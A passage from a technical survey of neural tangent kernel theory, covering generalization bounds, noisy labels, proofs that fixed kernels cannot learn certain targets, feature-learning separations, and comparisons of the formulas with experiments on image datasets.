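| Chen and colleagues, full gradient descent | Deep, ReLU | L^22/γ^8 | The smaller of 4^L L²√m/(γ√n) and L^(3/2)/(γ√n) + L^(11/3)/(m^(1/6) γ^(4/3)) |
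| Li, Guo and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n³d L^16/γ^8 | L^6/(γ²n) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Li, Guo and colleagues tested the predicted rate on the parity problem, where 1/(γ²n) becomes d²/n. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of 128 neurons for 500 steps, varying either n with d fixed at 6 or d with n fixed at 64. In both cases the test error was about 0.15 d²/n, so the predicted rate seems to hold well at a width far below the one the theorem requires. With d = 6, though, a training set can contain a large part of the 64 possible inputs, so memorisation may explain some of the low error.

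### Noisy labels

Wrong labels destroy the margin because they can give nearly identical inputs opposite labels. Chen and colleagues allow a fraction of the training examples to violate the margin condition, and both their bound and Cao and Gu's still hold if the reference model has some loss. But the bounds multiply this loss by a constant. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, no function can have an expected logistic loss below about 0.056. For large n and fixed R, Cao and Gu's factor of 4 then makes the error bound at least about 0.22. Chen and colleagues' bound for stochastic gradient descent has a factor of 24 and exceeds 1. The two-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang has a factor of 1 on OPT.

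For regression, a sharper result is available. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, take f* to be the average label at each input and bound the expected squared distance between the trained network and f*. The labels can be noisy as long as they stay between −1 and 1. Two numbers describe the difficulty of the problem. Both use the eigenvalues μ_i of the infinite-width kernel over the whole input distribution:

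- β > 0 measures the smoothness of f*. If f_i is the component of f* along the i-th eigenfunction, the sum of (f_i/μ_i^β)² must be finite. For β = 1/2, this means that f* has a finite kernel norm.
- γ′, between 0 and 1, measures the richness of the kernel and has nothing to do with the margin γ. The sum of μ_i/(μ_i + t) must grow no faster than t^(−γ′) as t goes to zero. This holds for γ′ = 1 with any kernel of this type, and for a smaller γ′ if μ_i falls like i^(−1/γ′).

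If 2β + γ′ > 1 and the network is wide enough, gradient descent achieves an error of order

n^(−2β/(2β+γ′)),

apart from logarithms. This is the best rate that any method can guarantee for all problems with the same β and γ′, and kernel regression with early stopping achieves it too. For a two-layer network and inputs uniform on the sphere, γ′ = (d − 1)/d. With β = 1/2, the rate becomes n^(−d/(2d−1)), the same as in Hu and colleagues' result for two layers.

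Training must stop after about n^(1/(2β+γ′)) steps of constant size. After T steps, the part of f* that the network hasn't learned contributes an error of order T^(−2β), while the noise it has fitted contributes about T^γ′/n. The two are equal at the stopping time, which is about 100 steps for 10,000 examples, β = 1/2 and γ′ = 1, ignoring constants. Longer training would fit more of the noise, which can cause the failure that Hu and colleagues proved for two layers.

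The proof approximates the trained network by its linearisation, then by kernel regression with the finite-width kernel, then by kernel regression with the infinite-width kernel, and finally by f*. The first three approximations together contribute an error of order L^(14/3) T^4/m^(1/3). Making this as small as T^(−2β) requires m to be at least of order L^14 T^(12+6β). In the case with 10,000 examples, that is 10^30 neurons per layer, without counting the factor L^14. The theorem doesn't assume that λ0 is positive, and the width it requires is polynomial in L, n and d.

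The rate is optimal only for a given β, and β depends on the kernel. A function whose main components lie along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues can have a very small β or a very large norm. With γ′ = 1, halving the error takes about four times as many examples for β = 1/2, but about 2,000 times as many for β = 0.05.

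## Proofs of what a fixed kernel cannot learn

An upper bound on the error can be large because the task is hard for the kernel or because the proof is loose, and lower bounds show which. Several groups have proved that, on particular tasks, every predictor a fixed kernel can produce has a large error. They have also proved that a network whose features change during training can do much better with the same resources, a gap that better constants cannot close.

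### Counting polynomials

After training on n examples, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_n). Penalties and early stopping change the weights but not the functions, so the predictor always lies in a space of at most n dimensions. If the possible targets fill a space of many more dimensions, most of them lie largely outside the predictor's space.

Polynomials supply such spaces. On a sphere in d dimensions, a function splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of independent functions of degree q is

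B(d, q) = (2q + d − 2)/q × C(q + d − 3, q − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For fixed q, this grows like d^q/q!. With d = 100, there are 171,600 independent functions of degree 3 and 4,416,225 of degree 4.

For inputs on a sphere, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere, rotating the target therefore does not change the kernel's average error. Averaged over all rotations, a target of degree q is spread evenly over the B(d, q) independent functions of that degree, so the n kernel functions, one per example, capture on average at most n/B(d, q) of its mean square. For d = 100 and 100,000 examples, that is at most 58% for a target of degree 3 and 2.3% for degree 4.

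*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a sharper result for arbitrary targets as d grows. If n is smaller than d^(q+1) by at least a small power of d, the error of any rotation-invariant kernel is at least the mean square of the target's part above degree q. If n is also well above d^q log d and the kernel contains every degree up to q, kernel regression with a small enough penalty reaches this bound, so tuning the penalty can't reduce the error any further. The lower bound covers the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian starting weights.

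The lower bound also shows that Arora and colleagues' guarantee for labels (β · x)^p, which uses d^p examples, is roughly tight on uniform data, because the kernel needs about that many to fit the degree-p part.

Finite width imposes a second limit. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a linearised network with fewer than about d^(q+1) neurons cannot fit any part of the target above degree q + 1, even with unlimited data. In simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, linearised networks did no better than a constant prediction on the cubic Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i). When the neurons pointed along the coordinate axes, fitting only the output weights gave a much smaller error. The choice of directions used knowledge of the target, so this comparison shows what a network can represent but not whether gradient descent would find it.

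### A single neuron

The gap appears even when the target is a single neuron. Gradient descent on a single neuron can learn such a target from about d log d examples, under technical conditions on the activation. Ghorbani and colleagues contrast this with the kernel, whose error stays above a positive constant when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d.

That constant can be small. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, with weights of length 1 and inputs of length √d, the parts above degree 1 make up about 18% of the mean squared output, and the parts above degree 3 about 2.3%. A kernel therefore has an error of at least 18% with fewer than about d² examples, and at least 2.3% with fewer than about d⁴, which is 100 million when d = 100. The kernel learns a rough version of the neuron from fairly few examples, but each further improvement in accuracy takes many more.

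*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) bounds the number of features needed instead of the number of examples. Its first, simple case is the linear function w* · x, where w* has length 1. With high probability, any weighted sum of d/2 or fewer random linear features has a mean squared error of at least 1/4, because the features span a random subspace that misses much of w*.

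For the non-linear case, they took Gaussian inputs and the target ReLU(w* · x + b*), where w* has length d³ and b* is a suitable bias. If N random features with weights u_i approximate this target with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then with high probability

N × max_i |u_i| ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest weight must therefore be exponential in d. The bound holds for every direction of w* if the features are functions of a random linear map of the input, as in a random network of any depth. For arbitrary features, including the tangent features and the functions k(x, x_i), it holds for at least one w*.

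The proof uses a zigzag wave ψ(w · x), where w has length d and a random direction. The wave's squared correlation with any function fixed in advance, averaged over the directions of w, is exponentially small in d. A sum of fixed features with moderate weights therefore can't approximate the wave. But the wave is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons with coefficients of at most 2. If the features could approximate each of these neurons closely, they could also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one neuron.

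The theorem rules out only errors that are very small compared with the weighted sum w* · x. For d = 100, this sum has a standard deviation of a million, and the theorem excludes only errors below 0.02. When the weight vector is rescaled to length 1, the theorem excludes only errors smaller than some power of 1/d. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the condition on the size of the weights is unnecessary. If so, the number of features alone would have to be exponential.

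### A signal in two coordinates

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters: Generalization and Optimization of Neural Nets v.s. their Induced Kernel*, proved a gap between neural nets and their induced kernel in the number of examples needed for classification. They used the parity problem that Ji and Telgarsky later studied, where the label depends only on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero and the other d − 2 are noise.

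Four neurons are enough for this task, because |x_1| − |x_2| has the right sign on every input and each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. The network that minimises the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights misclassifies at most a share of order √(d/n) of new inputs, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. With n up to d², every weighted sum of the tangent kernel's functions misclassifies at least a constant share. The kernel averages over infinitely many random neurons, nearly all of which respond mainly to the noise coordinates. A function that concentrated on the two informative coordinates would have a very large kernel norm.

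The kernel's lower bound matches Ji and Telgarsky's upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The result for the network is weaker because it assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. Wei and colleagues proved that this happens in a polynomial number of steps, but their proof covers only an infinitely wide two-layer network trained by a noisy version of gradient descent, under smoothness conditions that the ReLU does not meet.

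In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), Allen-Zhu and Li questioned that assumption with an experiment. They used degree-6 polynomials that depend on only six of 40 input coordinates, for which they could construct a two-layer network with small weights by hand. Stochastic gradient descent on 5,000 examples never found a solution with comparably small weights, even with an exhaustive search over network sizes, learning rates and weight penalties.

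### Learning the simple part first

Allen-Zhu and Li therefore analysed stochastic gradient descent itself, without assuming that it finds the smallest weights. The earlier three-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang had already left the kernel regime, but they note that other fixed kernels can learn its target functions more or less efficiently. Their new targets have the form

H(x) = F(x) + α G(F(x)),

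where F and G are small two-layer networks with smooth activations and α is small. F is the simple and dominant part of the signal, and G is a correction that depends on the input only through F.

The learner is a three-layer ReLU network with a skip connection, which passes the first hidden layer's output directly to the final output. Both hidden layers train at the same time. The first learns F approximately, so the second has to learn only G as a function of F's few outputs. The number of examples needed depends on the complexity of F, not the complexity of the composition G(F(x)).

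In the example where kernels fail, each input coordinate is a random sign divided by √d. F selects q hidden coordinates and rescales them to ±1, and G multiplies them together. A kernel method must find the right product among C(d, q) possibilities, about 75 million for d = 100 and q = 5, but with n examples it has only n degrees of freedom per output.

Suppose that α = d^(−0.1) and q is fixed. The network then reaches a squared error of α^3.9 with about d^1.8 examples. Even with d^(0.9q) examples, every kernel method has an error above α² on at least 99% of the targets. Learning F alone leaves an error of order α², so on those targets the kernel methods learn essentially none of the correction.

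The guarantee for the network holds for any input distribution, but the proof that the kernel fails needs a special one. The guarantee's main weakness is that the error can't go below order α⁴, because the first layer learns F only to within about α. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their follow-up work removes this limit by showing that, with enough examples, training the second layer also corrects the first.

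### Finding the relevant directions

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied polynomials of degree p that depend on only r directions of a d-dimensional Gaussian input, with r much smaller than d. A kernel needs about d^p examples, because it can't adapt its features to those directions. A trained two-layer ReLU network needs about

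d²r + d r^p

examples, ignoring logarithms and a factor that measures how unevenly the target depends on the r directions. For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, this is 21,600 instead of 100 million.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from one gradient step on the hidden weights. The network starts with an output of zero, and the algorithm first subtracts the constant and linear parts of the labels. The gradient for a neuron with weights w is then proportional to the average of y 1{w · x ≥ 0} x. For Gaussian inputs, its leading term is a multiple of Hw, where H is the target's average Hessian. Since the target changes only along the r relevant directions, Hw lies in the space they span. The first step also includes a weight penalty that exactly cancels the random starting weights, so the new weights lie almost entirely in that space. The rest of training fits only the output weights, which is a convex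 problem in r dimensions instead of d.

A rough calculation explains the d² in the formula. For a random w of length 1 and a fixed r, the useful part Hw has length of order 1/√d, while averaging over n examples leaves noise of order √(d/n). The useful part exceeds the noise once n is larger than d².

The hidden features are also reusable. Retraining the output layer to fit a second polynomial in the same r directions takes about r^p examples, whatever the input dimension. A fixed kernel learns no features from the first polynomial, so fitting it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for the second.

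The mechanism requires H to have rank r, so that the target's quadratic part involves every relevant direction. Damian and colleagues estimate that, without this condition, gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials in a single direction. The estimate is a heuristic for ordinary gradient descent because it treats sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

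For targets that depend on one direction, the number of examples a network needs depends largely on j, the lowest degree in the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials (polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution). *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives a bound of about d^(j/2+2) examples for a two-layer network trained in two stages, compared with d^p for kernels, where d is the input dimension and p is the target's highest degree. If the target has a single degree, so j = p, the network's bound is better only when p is above 4.

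### Separations from 2026

The gaps so far grow with the input dimension. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) instead kept the inputs on a circle and varied the depth of the target. Their target is a sawtooth built by composing a two-neuron function with itself L times. Each layer doubles the number of peaks, so 20 layers produce 524,288. At every fixed kernel depth, the tangent kernel's eigenvalue at frequency k falls like 1/k², which makes a function that oscillates this fast extremely hard for the kernel to learn.

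They state that the kernel needs at least order 4^L examples, while the best possible method for networks of this size needs a number polynomial in L. The figure 4^L seems too high for a well-tuned kernel, for which order 2^L should be enough, though the gap is still exponential with that figure. On the circle, kernel interpolation with little noise behaves much like joining neighbouring points with straight lines, so it should need only a few points for each of the roughly 2^L peaks.

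The sawtooth doesn't show an advantage of gradient descent, however, because training a network on it fails even at moderate L. Ganguli and Constantinescu therefore used sparse parities in their experiments, where the label is the product of a few hidden signs. A standard two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude below the kernel's on these parities. The kernel was as good or better on smooth targets.

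Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, answered an open question from COLT 2026, a conference on learning theory: can learned features have a computational advantage when the algorithm must succeed on every input distribution? The inputs consist of b blocks of b² bits. The target is true if at least one block satisfies its own hidden condition, which requires certain bits in the block to have certain values. Any fixed list of features that can represent all such targets by the sign of a weighted sum must contain at least 2^(cb) features, for some constant c > 0. A two-layer ReLU network learns them to any chosen error ε below 1/4 in time

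exp(O(b^(2/3) log²(b/ε))).

After one step on the hidden weights, some neurons count the bits that violate a block's condition. Training the output layer then combines these counts to approximate the conditions. The algorithm adds noise to the biases during the first step, and the network's structure already reflects the division into blocks. The advantage also appears only for extremely large inputs. With every constant set to 1 and ε ignored, the network's exponent is smaller than b only when b exceeds about 25 million, which means inputs of more than 10^22 bits.

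The ResNet theorem's guarantee for the network holds for any input distribution, so Barzilai goes too far in describing all earlier separations as tied to a specific one. But the ResNet theorem concerns regression and reaches only an error of order α⁴, whereas Barzilai's theorem covers classification at any fixed error, with a gap larger than any polynomial.

The table compares the results, ignoring constants and logarithms.

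| Target | Fixed kernel or features | Network | Main condition on the network's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Constant error at any fixed power of d examples | d examples | The learner is also a single neuron |
| Signal in two coordinates | d² examples | d examples | Training finds the global minimum |
| F + αG(F), with a product of q coordinates | More than d^(0.9q) examples | d^1.8 examples | Error stays of order α⁴ |
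| Degree p in r directions | d^p examples | d²r + d r^p examples | Gaussian inputs, suitable quadratic part |
| Sawtooth of depth L | Exponential in L | Polynomial in L | Best possible method, not gradient descent |
| Conditions on b blocks | 2^(cb) features | exp(b^(2/3)) time | Known blocks, two-stage training |

### Gradient descent may need the kernel's head start

In several of these examples the kernel fails to reach a low error but still learns something. It can learn F in the ResNet example, and the quadratic part of Damian and colleagues' polynomials from about d² samples. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked whether gradient descent can succeed only when the kernel achieves this kind of partial success. For labels of +1 and −1, always predicting 0 gives a squared loss of 1/2, and they call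 any improvement on this an edge.

They proved that if the network's starting output is zero and gradient descent reliably reaches a small error, then the tangent kernel at the start must have an edge that is at least polynomially small. The first gradient step shows why. With zero output, the gradient of the expected loss is −v, where v is the average of y∇f(x). Suppose that each gradient estimate can be wrong by up to τ. If v is shorter than τ, zero is an admissible estimate and training may never leave the start. If v is at least as long as τ, consider the linearised predictor t v · ∇f(x). Its loss is at most

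1/2 − t‖v‖² + t² C² ‖v‖²/2,

where C bounds the length of ∇f. Choosing t = 1/C² gives an edge of at least τ²/(2C²). Estimating a gradient from n examples makes τ of order C/√n, so the guaranteed edge is of order 1/n.

Such an edge can be far too small to be useful by itself. Malach and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the label is the product of q hidden signs and the data mix uniform inputs with biased ones, whose coordinates have mean 1/2. Among the biased inputs, the product of a coordinate and the label averages 2^(−(q−1)) if the coordinate is relevant and 2^(−(q+1)) if it is not. A linear predictor can detect this fourfold difference. Their specially built model uses the difference to identify the relevant coordinates, then outputs their product with zero error. As the share of biased inputs shrinks, the edge of every kernel of reasonable size goes to zero.

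This result depends on the network's starting output being zero. Malach and colleagues constructed another problem in which gradient descent succeeds from a non-zero start, although no kernel of reasonable size has a useful edge. For the squared loss, some other random start always gives a tangent kernel with an edge, but choosing it may require knowing the input distribution. Many proofs in the kernel regime pair neurons to make the starting output zero, as does Damian and colleagues' algorithm. For networks that start this way, feature learning can greatly amplify the signal that the tangent kernel detects, but it needs some signal to begin with.

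### When the inputs have structure too

Most of the large gaps depend on inputs that spread evenly over many dimensions while the target depends on only a few. Real data may not look like this. In an image, for example, most of the variation and most of the information about the label lie in the low frequencies. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, modelled this by letting the target depend on d_0 directions in which the inputs have v times as much variance as in the others. In the kernel's sample requirements, the effective dimension

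d_eff = max(d_0, d/v)

then replaces d. With about d_eff^q examples, up to logarithms, the kernel fits the target's part of degree at most q.

Suppose that the inputs have d = 1,000 dimensions and the target depends on only d_0 = 10 directions. If all directions have equal variance, fitting a cubic with the kernel takes about 10^9 examples, ignoring constants. If the relevant directions have 10 times the variance of the others, it takes about 10^6, and if they have 100 times the variance, about 1,000. The kernel's features are still fixed, but it needs fewer examples because the inputs vary most in the relevant directions.

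Under this model, noise in the irrelevant directions should hurt kernels more than networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten classes. They added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images. On the original images, a two-layer network, its linearisation and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the linearised network and the kernels rapidly lost accuracy, while the trained network lost much less.

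## The formulas calculated on real images

Proofs that a kernel cannot learn certain functions use targets chosen to be hard for it. On real images, the difficulty depends on how the labels align with the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Arora and colleagues calculated this alignment to test their formula for training speed and their bound on test error, and later work has made similar calculations for deeper networks.

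### Training speed along each eigenvector

The speed formula, which appeared earlier alongside the distance the weights move, gives the length of the error vector after k steps as

√(Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i · y)²).

It is exact for kernel regression with H∞ that starts from zero, because each step then multiplies the error by I − ηH∞. The real network follows the same rule with a small disturbance ζ(k) at each step, which comes from neurons that switch on or off and from the difference between H(k) and H∞. Applying the rule k times gives

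u(k) − y = −(I − ηH∞)^k y + (I − ηH∞)^k u(0) + Σ_j (I − ηH∞)^j ζ(k−1−j), with j running from 0 to k−1.

The first term is the formula. The second comes from the random starting output and has length at most of order √n κ/δ. The third is the sum of the disturbances. Each disturbance keeps shrinking after it occurs, and later ones are smaller because the error is smaller, so the sum stays below order n^(7/2)/(√m λ0² κ δ²). For the formula to be accurate to within ε, the theorem therefore requires κ to be at most of order εδ/√n and m at least of order n^7/(λ0^4 κ² δ^4 ε²).

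*A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (Kim, Lozano and Yang, 2020) keeps the first two terms together by replacing y with y − u(0) in the formula. The starting output then no longer counts as an error, and κ doesn't have to be small.

The two-point example shows how much the labels matter. The table uses η = 0.5 and a starting output of zero, so the error vector has length 1.41 before training.

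| Angle between inputs | Labels | Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | (1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.025 |
| 60 degrees | (1, −1) | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 radians | (1, 1) | 0.982 | 0.509 | 0.0017 |
| 0.1 radians | (1, −1) | 0.018 | 0.991 | 1.29 |

The labels (1, 0) have equal components along both eigenvectors. At 60 degrees, their error after ten steps is 0.11, almost all of it along the slow direction (1, −1). The convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, if it applied at this step size, would guarantee only that the error for (1, 1) or (1, −1) is below 0.92.

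### True, random and worst-case labels

Arora and colleagues tested these ideas on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, labelled +1 and −1. Each dataset had 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images, all scaled to length 1. The network had 10,000 hidden neurons and an initialisation scale of κ = 0.01. They trained only the hidden weights, using full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, until the training loss converged.

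On both datasets, the eigenvalues of H∞ fall off quickly. The true labels have their largest components along the top eigenvectors, while random labels have components of similar size along all of them. For random labels, the expected squared error after k steps is Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k), which is roughly the number of eigenvectors that training has not yet fitted.

The training curves followed the predicted order. The network fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and was slowest on artificial labels proportional to the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This supports the explanation of why random labels take longer to fit. However, the comparison tests only the order of the curves, not whether the formula gives the right loss at each step.

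The experiment also doesn't test the theorem itself, because it is far outside the theorem's conditions. With n = 10,000, the vector of labels has Euclidean length 100. Suppose we want the formula to be accurate to within ε = 1, with δ = 0.1. Even with the largest possible λ0, which is 1/2, and the experiment's own κ, the theorem requires about 10^37 neurons, ignoring the constant, and the experiment used 10^4. The step size was also far above the theorem's limit, which is of order λ0/n², and λ0/n² is at most 5 × 10^(−9) here. The results therefore suggest that the kernel description holds well beyond the range in which anyone has proved it.

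### The error bound on partly random labels

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues gave random labels to a chosen share of the images in both the training and test data. They compared the main term of their bound, √(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n), with the trained network's absolute error and classification error. All three rose with the share of random labels, and the main term almost matched the trend of the errors.

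Matching the trend is a much weaker result than giving a useful number. If a fraction p of the labels is random, about p/2 of all labels are wrong. The earlier calculation for flipped labels then shows that the main term is typically at least 2√(p(2 − p)), whatever the images are.

| Share of random labels | Lowest possible test error | Main term is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.28 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.49 |
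| 10% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.0 |

Guessing at random gives an error of 0.5, so the bound is uninformative once about 3% of the labels are random. These minimum values assume that all the eigenvalues equal 1/2, but on images most are much smaller, which makes the bound larger. If the average of 1/λ_i were 20, the main term for fully random labels would be about 6.3.

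With the true labels, the main term can be smaller, but it still doesn't bound the error of the network in the experiment, because the generalisation theorem requires κ to be at most of order λ0δ/n, or about 5 × 10^(−6) at best, and the experiment used 0.01. The calculation can be used to compare sets of labels on the same images, and can indicate before training that one set will be harder to learn than another.

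Comparing training sets of different sizes is less successful. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) notes that if the labels come from a function with a finite kernel norm, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y never exceeds the square of that norm, so the main term should fall like 1/√n. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, checked this on Fashion-MNIST with the tangent kernel of a randomly initialised ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. They calculated the norm of the kernel solution divided by √n, which has the same form as the main term. It rose as n increased, even though the test error fell. They found the same pattern with other networks and datasets.

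A bound of this form therefore wrongly implies that more data makes the kernel's predictions worse. Wei and colleagues conclude that, for practical purposes, the function behind real image labels has an infinite kernel norm. A wider network would not solve this problem, because it remains even when the network behaves exactly like its kernel.

### Better predictions of the kernel's error

The same kernel matrix can give an accurate estimate of test error if one gives up the guarantee. Wei and colleagues used generalised cross-validation, a method that Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978. For kernel regression with a penalty λ on the squared norm, it estimates the expected squared error on new data as

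(average squared training error) / ((1/n) Σ_i λ/(λ + ν_i))²,

where the ν_i are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n. The denominator is small when the model is flexible enough to fit almost any labels, and it corrects for the training error being too optimistic. As the penalty goes to zero, the numerator and denominator both vanish, but their ratio approaches

n yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)².

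For random labels of +1 and −1, the average of this expression is n tr K⁻²/(tr K⁻¹)², which is at least 1. Always predicting zero gives a squared error of 1, so the estimate correctly shows that there is nothing to learn.

The estimates were accurate for a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties, and for the kernels of both untrained and pretrained residual networks. Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues alone could not explain the errors. Kernels from pretrained networks did better than those from untrained ones, although their eigenvalues decayed less favourably, because the labels aligned better with their top eigenvectors.

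*Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a kernel's test error changes with n on datasets including ImageNet. The prediction uses only the images' covariance matrix and a decomposition of the target into polynomials. The method covers common kernels that, like the tangent kernel of a fully connected network, don't change when all the inputs are rotated.

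Both methods predict the error of kernel regression. They apply to a trained network only as far as its kernel stays fixed.

### Why real training is faster than the worst case

The standard convergence rate depends on λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is tiny on real images and cannot increase as the dataset grows. Kim and colleagues calculated λ0 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at different sample sizes n and, as expected, found that it did not grow with n.

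In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) compared this worst-case rate with the training of a convolutional ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 200 steps of full gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The worst-case bound after k steps is the starting loss times e^(−ηλ_min k), where η is the step size and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K at the start. After 200 steps the exponent is −2λ_min, so halving the bound would require a λ_min of about 0.35. In the experiment λ_min was so small that the bound stayed nearly flat, while the measured loss fell quickly.

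To explain the difference, they measured how the components of the labels depend on the eigenvalues. They split CIFAR-10 into 500 batches of 100 images, because small eigenvalues are hard to calculate precisely for larger matrices, and averaged the results over the batches. Except at the top few eigenvalues, they found

(v_i · y)² ∝ λ_i² and (v_i · r)² ∝ λ_i,

where r = u − y is the vector of errors. The same powers appeared in a fully connected network with five hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They also persisted during training.

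The power of 2 could come from pairs of nearby inputs. If two inputs are a small distance s apart, the smaller eigenvalue λ of the two-layer kernel is about s/(2π), with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The squared component of the labels along this eigenvector is (y_1 − y_2)²/2. If the labels differ by at most a constant times s, this component is at most of order s², and therefore at most of order λ². For larger datasets, Marreddy and Liu prove such a bound for at least one eigenvector when the data contain a very close pair.

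This argument gives only an upper limit. In the two-point case, for example, the component is exactly zero if two nearby images have the same class label. The proof also doesn't establish a power law across the whole spectrum. For the errors, Marreddy and Liu suggest that the network's starting output varies about as smoothly as the labels. But the same reasoning would then give the errors a power of 2 too, so it doesn't explain the measured power of 1.

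### A convergence bound from the whole spectrum

If (v_i · r)² is equal to cλ_i at the start, for some constant c, the formula for training speed gives a loss of

(c/2) Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) λ_i = (c/2) tr[(I − ηK)^(2k) K].

The corresponding sum for random labels lacks the final factor λ_i, so an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 has the same weight as one with eigenvalue 1. In Marreddy and Liu's formula it has only a hundredth of the weight, so the slow directions contribute little to the loss. The curve from their formula closely followed the measured one for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and they report similar agreement for their other networks and datasets.

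They also calculate how long training takes if the eigenvalues fall like i^(−q). With q = 2, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2) log(1/ε)/η steps, compared with n² log(1/ε)/η under the worst-case rate. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants, some of which can depend on n. The advantage disappears for very small ε, because training must then fit the slow directions too.

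The theorem behind the curve needs stronger assumptions than the measurements support:

- Every squared component of the starting error must lie in a narrow band around cλ_i. This includes the top eigenvalues, where the measured pattern breaks down, and it must hold for the actual training set, whereas the measurements are averages over many batches.
- The network's gradient must change smoothly with its weights. The ReLU networks in the experiments don't satisfy this condition.
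- With L hidden layers, the width must be at least of order nR^(6L+2)/(λ_min² ε²), ignoring logarithms, where R is at least 8/λ_min.

The smallest eigenvalue no longer determines the rate, but the required width grows as λ_min^(−(6L+4)). For five hidden layers, 1,000 images and λ_min = 0.01, the required width is about 10^100 even for ε close to 1. The convolutional layers in the experiment had between 32 and 256 channels. The theorem does not cover such practical networks, so the close match is an empirical finding, as in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. It was also observed over only 200 steps at a small step size. Marreddy and Liu exclude larger step sizes, at which the network leaves the kernel regime.

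Their attempt to improve the bound on test error is less convincing. If (v_i · y)² = cλ_i², then yᵀK⁻¹y = c tr K, from which they conclude that the test loss is at most of order tr K/n. But substituting that value of yᵀK⁻¹y into the bound of Arora and colleagues gives √(2c tr K/n), so the claimed bound is missing a square root. For the two-layer kernel, tr H∞ is always n/2, so the main term is √c, which shrinks with more data only if c does. They don't show that c shrinks, and the measurements of Wei and colleagues suggest that we shouldn't assume it.

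### Choosing a width before training

The smallest eigenvalue may still be useful for estimating how wide a network needs to be. In *Training-Free Determination of Network Width via Neural Tangent Kernel*, Sunada, Yamasaki and Maki (2026) argue from theory and experiments that the smallest eigenvalue of the finite network's kernel strongly influences test loss. Their metric, calculated at initialisation, estimates the "cardinal width", beyond which widening the network no longer improves its performance on new data. The metric worked on several datasets and architectures.

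We can see why this eigenvalue levels off as the network gets wider from the two inputs 60 degrees apart. With a single hidden neuron, the smallest eigenvalue is positive only if the neuron is on for both inputs. This happens with probability 1/3, and the eigenvalue is then 1/2, so its average is 1/6. As the width grows, the eigenvalue approaches λ0 = 1/3. For any dataset, its average at finite width is at most λ0, because the smallest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is at least the average of their smallest eigenvalues. With n inputs in d dimensions, the eigenvalue is zero when the number of trained weights, md, is less than n.

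The width at which the eigenvalue levels off can thus be far smaller than the widths in the convergence theorems, which must also be large enough to limit how much the kernel changes during training. The eigenvalue depends only on the inputs and the random initial weights, so it is the same for true and random labels. It can help in choosing a width, but it can't be used to predict how accurate the trained network will be.

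## Trained networks compared with their kernels

Researchers have tested how closely trained networks behave like their kernels by comparing the networks' accuracy with that of classifiers that use the exact infinite-width kernels, and by measuring how much the tangent kernel changes during training.

A difference in accuracy can show that a practical network learns something its kernel misses, but it can't refute a convergence theorem. Those theorems concern the training error of extremely wide networks, and their conditions do not cover the networks in these experiments.

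### The exact kernel of a convolutional network

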